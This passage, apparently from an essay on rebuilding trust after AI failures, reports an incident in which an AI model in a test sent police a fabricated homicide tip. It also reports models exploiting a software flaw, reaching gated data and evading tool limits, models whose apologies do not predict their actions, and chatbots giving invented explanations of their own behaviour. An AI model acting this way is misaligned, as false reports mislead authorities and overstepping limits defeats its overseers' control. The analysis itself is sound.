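National surveys cannot isolate the effect of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal on trust. Trust in Dutch political institutions rose in 2020, early in the pandemic, then fell sharply. The scandal was one likely reason for the fall, but people also lived through lockdowns and the longest cabinet formation in the country's history.

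### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, from the Philadelphia police, had a form for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives this wording and Anthropic's limits on the model. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

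People could classify this failure as a lie to the police, which it would have been if a human had sent the tip, or as a competence failure by whoever wrote instructions with such a gap and ran the test on live websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups it with cases in which the model submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. The report also covers cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool.

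Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that when the model cannot finish a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip fits that description less well, because the instructions did not prohibit the model from using the form.

The police objected to the tip itself and called the company's delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the company told the police on 7 October. On those dates, the tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to tell the police. A promise to report incidents faster would therefore address only a small part of the delay, because most of it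 came from monitoring that had missed the tip.

Anthropic published its report two days after telling the police. It said that it had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House, and that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". In Philadelphia that was partly luck, because the police website had marked the tip as spam and it never reached investigators. The police department's statement, quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), emphasized that such a tip could affect "real victims, grieving families and investigators". The company was assessing the harm that occurred, while the police were also objecting to the act itself.

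Rosenberg reported in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) that police officials met representatives of Anthropic. The company said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and that it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these".

The internet cut-off is the stronger of those two measures. It makes some tests less realistic, even though the company needs to know how its models behave online, and it prevents a repeat from that source even if the model has not improved, whereas changes to training only make a repeat less likely. But the public has to take Anthropic's word for both, and the company itself will judge when the monitoring is good enough to restore access.

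The report is also hard to check. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and gave few details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are reasonable grounds, and the agencies can still compare its account with their own records, as the Philadelphia police did when they found the tip. Anthropic disclosed more about a separate set of cybersecurity incidents that it assessed in September, releasing a transcript so that others could build on its analysis.

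Cruise's regulator said it had heard the worst fact from somebody else, whereas the Philadelphia police heard the worst fact in their case from Anthropic, though late. That difference should help Anthropic, since the damage from deception lasted much longer in the experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues, but nobody appears to have measured whether it did. News reports at the time described no suspension or other penalty by a regulator, and the only new limit on Anthropic's tests was one the company set itself.

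## Whether repair builds trust the system has not earned

A hospital can win back its doctors' trust in an AI system by improving the system, or merely by talking about its failures more skilfully. If doctors regain trust in a system that hasn't improved, they may trust it more than it deserves, which puts their patients at risk. Better techniques for repairing trust could therefore help organisations get through a scandal without fixing the system.

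### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

Calibration, the match between trust and trustworthiness, can fail in either direction. People who trust a system too much rely on it where they shouldn't, while those who trust it too little reject help they could have used. Lee and See describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers in this way, and advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Trust is unearned when it exceeds what a system's conduct and safeguards justify, so the term applies to trust in the system's moral behaviour as well as its skill.

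People can have the right level of trust in a system overall but still trust it too much in some uses and too little in others. Lee and See call trust specific when it varies with the system's function or the situation it works in. A doctor with specific trust might accept the hospital system's rankings of kidney patients but check its rankings of stroke patients.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted if it comes from the system's trustworthiness, so that making the system worse would make people trust it less. Suppose a doctor trusts a program because its screens look polished. If the program happens to be excellent, her trust matches its quality, but it is still unwarranted because she would have trusted a bad program with the same screens just as much. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI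 Interaction* (2023) likewise allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues derive a test from this definition, in which researchers measure people's trust, change how trustworthy the system really is, and measure trust again. Researchers could apply this test to an apology by fixing a fault for half of the participants, then giving everyone the same apology and some time with the system. If trust rose by 30 points in both groups, none of the rise would be warranted. If it rose by 30 points with the fix and 5 without, most of the rise in the first group would be warranted. Experiments on repair usually vary the message and keep the system's later behaviour the same, so they cannot make this comparison.

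Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep a particular "contract", a stated or implied commitment about what it will do. In case B, where the hospital's system ranks patients by expected years of life, a doctor may have excellent reasons to trust it to follow that rule but no reason to trust it to give older patients an equal chance. Whether her trust is unearned depends on which commitment she trusts the system to keep.

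### A thousand recommendations

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 10% of them are ethically objectionable, and staff accept 40% without reviewing them. Of the 100 objectionable recommendations, 40 get through. If a persuasive apology from the organisation then raises the share accepted without review to 70%, 70 get through. If engineers had cut the objectionable share to 2%, only 14 would get through, even with staff accepting 70% without review.

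The last column of the table adds up the costs, on the assumption that a review costs one unit and an objectionable recommendation that gets through does 30 units of harm. (Nobody can really price an unjust refusal of a hospital bed in staff time, but the comparison needs some figure.)

| Situation | Accepted without review | Objectionable ones that get through | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
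| Before the apology | 40% | 40 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Apology, no fix | 70% | 70 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Fix, trust recovers | 70% | 14 | 300 | 720 |
| Fix, trust stays low | 40% | 8 | 600 | 840 |

Apologizing without fixing the system gives the worst result, although it saves 300 reviews. But after the fix, staff who still distrust the system spend more on reviews than they save by preventing harm. With these costs, skipping a review makes sense only if fewer than one recommendation in 30 is objectionable. The rate is well above that before the fix and below it afterward.

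The example assumes that reviewers catch every objectionable recommendation and that staff are as likely to accept a bad recommendation as a good one. Suppose instead that staff can often tell the two apart at a glance, and accept 75% of the good ones and 25% of the bad. They still accept 70% overall, but only 25 objectionable recommendations get through, fewer than before the apology. It therefore matters which recommendations people trust, as well as how many.

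### The argument against words alone

The case against relying on repair messages has four steps:

1. An organisation can raise trust with a message while leaving the system unchanged.
2. People cannot easily tell whether the system has changed.
3. If they trust an unchanged system more, they expose themselves or others to the same harm again.
4. Organisations should therefore not use such messages alone.

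There is good evidence that messages can raise trust, at least after ordinary mistakes, as they did in the Lego-building experiment and the one reported by TU Dortmund. People also respond to cues that have even less to do with quality. Lee and See describe a survey of more than 1,400 people in which website credibility depended heavily on features such as fast responses, a postal address and photographs of the organisation. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

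One objection is that these gains are too small to worry about. Esterwood and Robert found only a small average effect in their pooled robot studies, and a message that barely changes trust can't create much misplaced trust. The objection is fair against the claim that a typical apology lifts acceptance from 40% to 70%. If acceptance followed trust exactly, an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation would lift it from 40% to about 48%, so people would accept about 48 of every 100 objectionable recommendations instead of 40.

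However, a system that makes a million recommendations a year would then let through about 8,000 more. Defending repair messages by saying they hardly work also means giving up most of the benefits claimed for them.

Whether people can detect a change depends on what they see. Someone using a chatbot may notice at once that it has repeated a mistake, but a patient sees only one ranking. A doctor could check a sample of recommendations, but it would have to be large. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that engineers have cut the share of objectionable recommendations from 10% to 2% and that they have done nothing. If she reviews ten recommendations and finds nothing wrong, her confidence in the fix should rise only from 50% to 70%. It would take 30 clean reviews in a row to reach 93%.

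A successful apology also makes this kind of evidence scarcer, because staff who trust the system more review less of its work. The hospital itself has less excuse for not knowing whether the fix is real, because it can add up the records. Even at 70% acceptance, its staff review 300 recommendations and should find about 30 objectionable ones if nothing has changed and about six if the fix is real.

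Automatic fault reports would not fully solve the problem for outsiders. In *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, Kureha (2023) considers a robot that sends its developers an error report whenever it apologises, but argues that the listener still cannot know whether the developers have corrected the error.

Kureha also recounts an example from Borenstein and colleagues of how misplaced trust leads to harm. A robot working with children accidentally injures one, apologises and promises to improve. The child trusts it again, although nobody has improved it. In a hospital the danger is less visible, because the apology reassures the doctor while the next patient bears the risk. But more trust does not always bring more harm. A doctor whose employer makes her follow every ranking will act the same way however much she trusts the system. In other cases, the system may have been safe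 enough to trust all along.

The conclusion is an objection to offering words in place of a needed correction, not to speaking while engineers work on one. It also applies only when the message doesn't help people protect themselves, and some messages do.

### The case for speaking

Defenders of repair can point to the last row of the table, where engineers fix the system but staff keep rejecting its good recommendations. This worry is realistic, since people sometimes abandon an algorithm after an error they would have forgiven in a human. If the system allocates beds better than tired doctors do, patients suffer when staff trust it too little as well as when they trust it too much.

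Saying nothing after a failure can also lead to unearned trust. A doctor who hears nothing cannot tell whether the hospital fixed the problem, hid it or never noticed it. Her trust may return as she forgets the failure, but forgetting is no better a reason to trust the system than an apology is.

A truthful account can also make people safer before engineers have changed anything. Suppose that all 100 objectionable recommendations in the example concern a group of 200 patients older than 80. If the hospital discloses this, staff can review those 200 recommendations and accept the other 800 (80%) without review. No objectionable recommendation gets through, even though the system is as bad as before. Similarly, Jacovi and colleagues argue that if a model is right only half the time, but an explanation shows people in which cases it tends to be right, they can reasonably trust it in those cases.

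Research on older automation supports this. Lee and See report that people will rely on a faulty machine if they know about the fault in advance, and that a small fault with unpredictable results damages trust more than a large but constant one. They also describe pilots who used an imperfect tool for predicting aircraft paths. Knowing the tool was imperfect helped them calibrate their trust and divide their attention sensibly between its predictions and the raw data.

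In *AI Apology*, a review of the field, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) write that apologies can comfort the victim, reaffirm a standard of conduct, and provide information that can help people work out what went wrong, calibrate their trust and adjust their expectations. They also list "demonstration", in which the offender carries out the promised reform and repair, as a component of an effective apology, so on their account a hospital that apologises but changes nothing has given an incomplete apology.

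*Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies*, the Lego experiment, concludes that telling people about failures is important for calibrating their trust, but bases this on a finding that trust rose. After an assistant has given wrong instructions, a rise could bring trust closer to the assistant's real reliability or push it further above. To find out which, researchers would have to compare people's trust with how often the instructions were right, and check whether people became better at catching the wrong ones.

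People may also not prefer the most informative message. Ashktorab and colleagues found that people preferred empathy to an explanation after biased career advice. A company that chose its apologies by customer ratings could end up with the ones from which customers learn least about when to be careful.

### Three hard cases

A denial can be a good way to repair trust if it is true, because it corrects a mistaken belief. A false denial builds trust by hiding the fault that should reduce it, and may also stop anyone from looking for that fault. If people later discover that the denial was false, a forgivable error can look like dishonesty, as it did for the tax accountant. If they never discover it, the result is worse for calibration because the misplaced trust persists.

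A speaker may not know whether its denial is true. A hospital's press officer may honestly deny a fault that the engineers haven't found yet, and a chatbot can produce a denial without consulting any record of what happened. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a robot's denial caused discomfort, but that reaction is a poor safeguard against false denials because a true one could cause it too. An organisation that hasn't checked should say that it is still investigating.

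An integrity failure presented as a technical fault is harder to judge, because every word of the announcement may be accurate. In case C, where somebody secretly set the system to favour profitable patients, the hospital could say that it has "corrected a configuration error", since the setting was wrong and engineers have removed it. Doctors may then be right to trust the next ranking. But the hospital would also be using the repair to protect trust in itself, because doctors who don't know the setting was deliberate will go on trusting the managers who chose it.

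In the scouting experiment, participants responded much better to an explanation that blamed a weak sensor than to one that described a deliberate choice. An organisation that selected messages only for their effect on trust would therefore learn to describe its failures as technical limitations.

When a chatbot tells a complaining customer that it will do better in future, the promise may be empty even if nobody intends to deceive. Magnus and colleagues point out that many chatbots keep nothing from a conversation once the user closes it. Others can remember, but the feature may cost money or be switched off for privacy, and users may not know whether they have it.

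Developers could still keep the promise by collecting complaints and retraining the model. The commitment would then be theirs, and an honest message would describe what they do with complaints and how long it takes. If they do nothing, the chatbot should say that the correction applies only to the current conversation. That is less comforting, but the customer will know to check the same point next time.

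### When language models apologise to each other

People could rely on machine apologies if a system that apologised usually went on to behave better. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was true of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the French company Mistral's Large 3. Two copies of the same model played a prisoner's dilemma in which points were penalties. In one version, each copy received 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received none and the other received 10.

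The researchers told the models what had supposedly happened in the previous round. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list that included remorse, repairing trust and future advantage. After seeing each other's messages and reasons, both chose again whether to cooperate. In a second experiment, a copy that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty points as compensation.

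The table covers cases in which a model learned that it had exploited a cooperative partner and then apologised.

| Model | Cooperated after an apology, first experiment | Paid compensation, second experiment | Cooperated after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 14 of 30 | 5 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

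An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini strongly predicted that it would cooperate next. When Mistral apologized after exploiting its partner, the apology predicted cooperation little better than a coin toss, even though Mistral paid compensation every time it could. Claude cooperated less often after paying than its apologies in the first experiment would suggest, but 14 cases are too few to say much about why.

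An apology could even predict more cooperation from one model and less from another. After a round in which both copies had defected, Claude cooperated 79% of the time if it apologised and 51% if it didn't. Mistral cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it didn't. Someone who gave every apology the same weight would trust some of these models too much and others too little.

The models' stated reasons were no better a guide. When Claude had exploited its partner and gave repairing trust as its reason, both copies cooperated in the next round about 74% of the time, compared with about 23% when Mistral gave that reason in the same situation.

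Some of the mismatch between the models' words and actions may come from confusion. Both Claude and Mistral sometimes recommended the defecting option as a way to cooperate. In the second experiment, Mistral apologised in all 30 cases in which its partner had exploited it, wrote about rebuilding trust, and then defected in all 30. Its messages had proposed that both copies choose the defecting option. A model that misreads the game can do exactly what it said it would and still harm its partner, so Ufeoshi and colleagues do not treat the mismatch as proof of deception.

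The experiment is also a limited guide to apologies made to people. The models chose when to apologise, so the results don't show that apologising changed what they did. The only losses were points, and play ended after the next choice, so offering compensation was less of a sacrifice than paying real money. Still, the results suggest that developers should measure how often a particular system does what its apologies imply, and that a good record for one model is weak evidence about another.

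### Whether an AI system can explain its own failure

An honest explanation of a decision helps people calibrate their trust only if whoever gives it knows how the decision was made. Jacovi and colleagues say that an explanation produces warranted trust when people understand how the system actually reasoned and find that reasoning acceptable. A plausible but invented explanation can reassure people just as much.

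Magnus and colleagues describe a user who asked a chatbot from the search company DuckDuckGo, running on the model Llama 3.1, for links to its sources. The chatbot said it could not provide any. When the user asked why, it replied that links might infringe copyright or look like endorsements. The user objected that this made no sense, and the chatbot withdrew that explanation. It then said that its training data contained no web addresses, that it had been told not to give links, and that it had no insight into the reasons for that policy.

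The last answer sounds more candid, but the user had no better way to check it than the earlier one. In another example, Google's Gemini wrote a story about a male surgeon, and when the user asked why, its reply cited "a subconscious bias on my part". A pattern in its training data is a likely cause, and presenting that as a personal failing does not help a user predict the next story.

These are single conversations, and the experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues tests something different. It shows that a stated reason may not predict the next action, but not that the reason was false, because somebody can sincerely want to repair trust and then choose badly. To test directly whether a model's account of its decision is accurate, researchers would need to compare it with independent evidence of what caused the decision.

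Engineers can get some of that evidence for a ranking system by changing only a patient's age and checking whether the ranking changes. A hospital that bases its public explanation on such tests can correct the system's own account where the results contradict it.

### Whether a machine can apologise at all

Magnus and colleagues think that no present chatbot can really apologise, for two main reasons. The first is that an apology is an act performed with words, like a judge's passing of a sentence, and it requires the speaker to have an attitude towards its own past act. A chatbot produces "I" because the word is common in the text it learned from, and repeating other people's first-person sentences does not give it first-person beliefs.

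Their other reason is moral. An apology works between people because each treats the other as someone who can recognise a wrong and decide to change. A chatbot has no change of heart to express, even if it does better next time. It may also apologise simply because someone complains. When a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that its bad answer "the other day" had cost $130, Copilot said it was really sorry before the user had said what the question was or shown that the answer was wrong.

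Magnus and colleagues object to the idea that people can treat a chatbot's apology as a useful fiction. They argue that pretending a chatbot is sorry only adds to the fiction about the chatbot and leads to nothing beyond it. Philosophers have defended the useful-fiction view for chatbots' factual statements. On that view, a user can learn a fact about the world by pretending that a chatbot is telling her something, just as someone can find a patch of sky by looking for Orion's belt without believing in a giant hunter.

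They allow an exception for calibrated apologies. If a chatbot apologised more strongly for graver mistakes, and did not apologise when it had made none, people could learn from its apologies what had happened and how serious it was. People cannot learn this from a chatbot that apologises after every complaint, however moving the apologies are. A calibrated chatbot still would not feel remorse, but its words would depend on the facts, as warranted trust requires.

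An AI system may also lack the standing to apologise. On Nick Smith's account, as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only those causally responsible for an offence can apologise for it. A ranking program that helped to cause the refusal of a bed might meet that condition, but it would fail others, such as regretting the act. Kelp and Simion (2025) argue that AI systems can have obligations because they have functions, much as a heart ought to pump blood. If they are right, a system can fail to do what it should without having a mind. It would not follow that the system owes anyone an apology, since a failing heart does not owe one either.

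Kureha argues that a robot's apology is really an act by the developers or operators who make the robot apologise. Since present robots cannot bear responsibility, the apology may draw blame away from people who can, and those people may then feel less pressure to make improvements. Kureha thinks Microsoft was right to apologise itself when its chatbot Tay posted hate speech in 2016, because the company had failed to guard against abuse.

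Kureha doesn't want to ban robot apologies altogether. The android Erica says "I'm sorry" when it fails to catch what someone said, and the only harm is that the person has to repeat it. People also apologise for things that are not their fault, and some Japanese agencies supply staff to apologise on a client's behalf. Kureha would decide case by case, based on how serious the human wrongdoing was and how much listeners actually blame the robot. By that standard, a hospital's ranking system could apologise for a slow screen, but the hospital itself should answer for a patient losing a bed.

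### Conditions for legitimate repair

Critics and defenders disagree less about particular messages than their general positions suggest. Both could accept a message that meets these conditions:

- Somebody has checked it against records or tests, and it does not disguise a deliberate choice as an accident.
- It says what has changed, or admits that nothing has, and warns people where they still need to take care.
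- Any promise comes from a person or organisation able to keep it, and outsiders can find out whether they did.
- After a serious wrong, the people responsible speak for themselves.
- Staff keep reviewing enough decisions to notice if the failure returns.

The critic and the defender would still disagree about timing. The critic may want an outside engineer to confirm the fix before the hospital tries to regain anyone's trust. The defender can answer that the doctors need to know about the fault today, and that the fix may take months. The hospital could satisfy both by warning the doctors at once and asking them to rely on the system again only after the engineer has confirmed the fix.

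In Case B there is no malfunction to fix, because the system is doing what the hospital wants. The hospital can explain the rule, show that the system follows it and offer appeals. Doctors who had suspected a malfunction or hidden favouritism would then have good reason to trust the system more. Doctors who think the rule is unjust already understand the system correctly. If a campaign made them trust the system's fairness while the rule and their view of it stayed the same, their trust would be worse calibrated than before.
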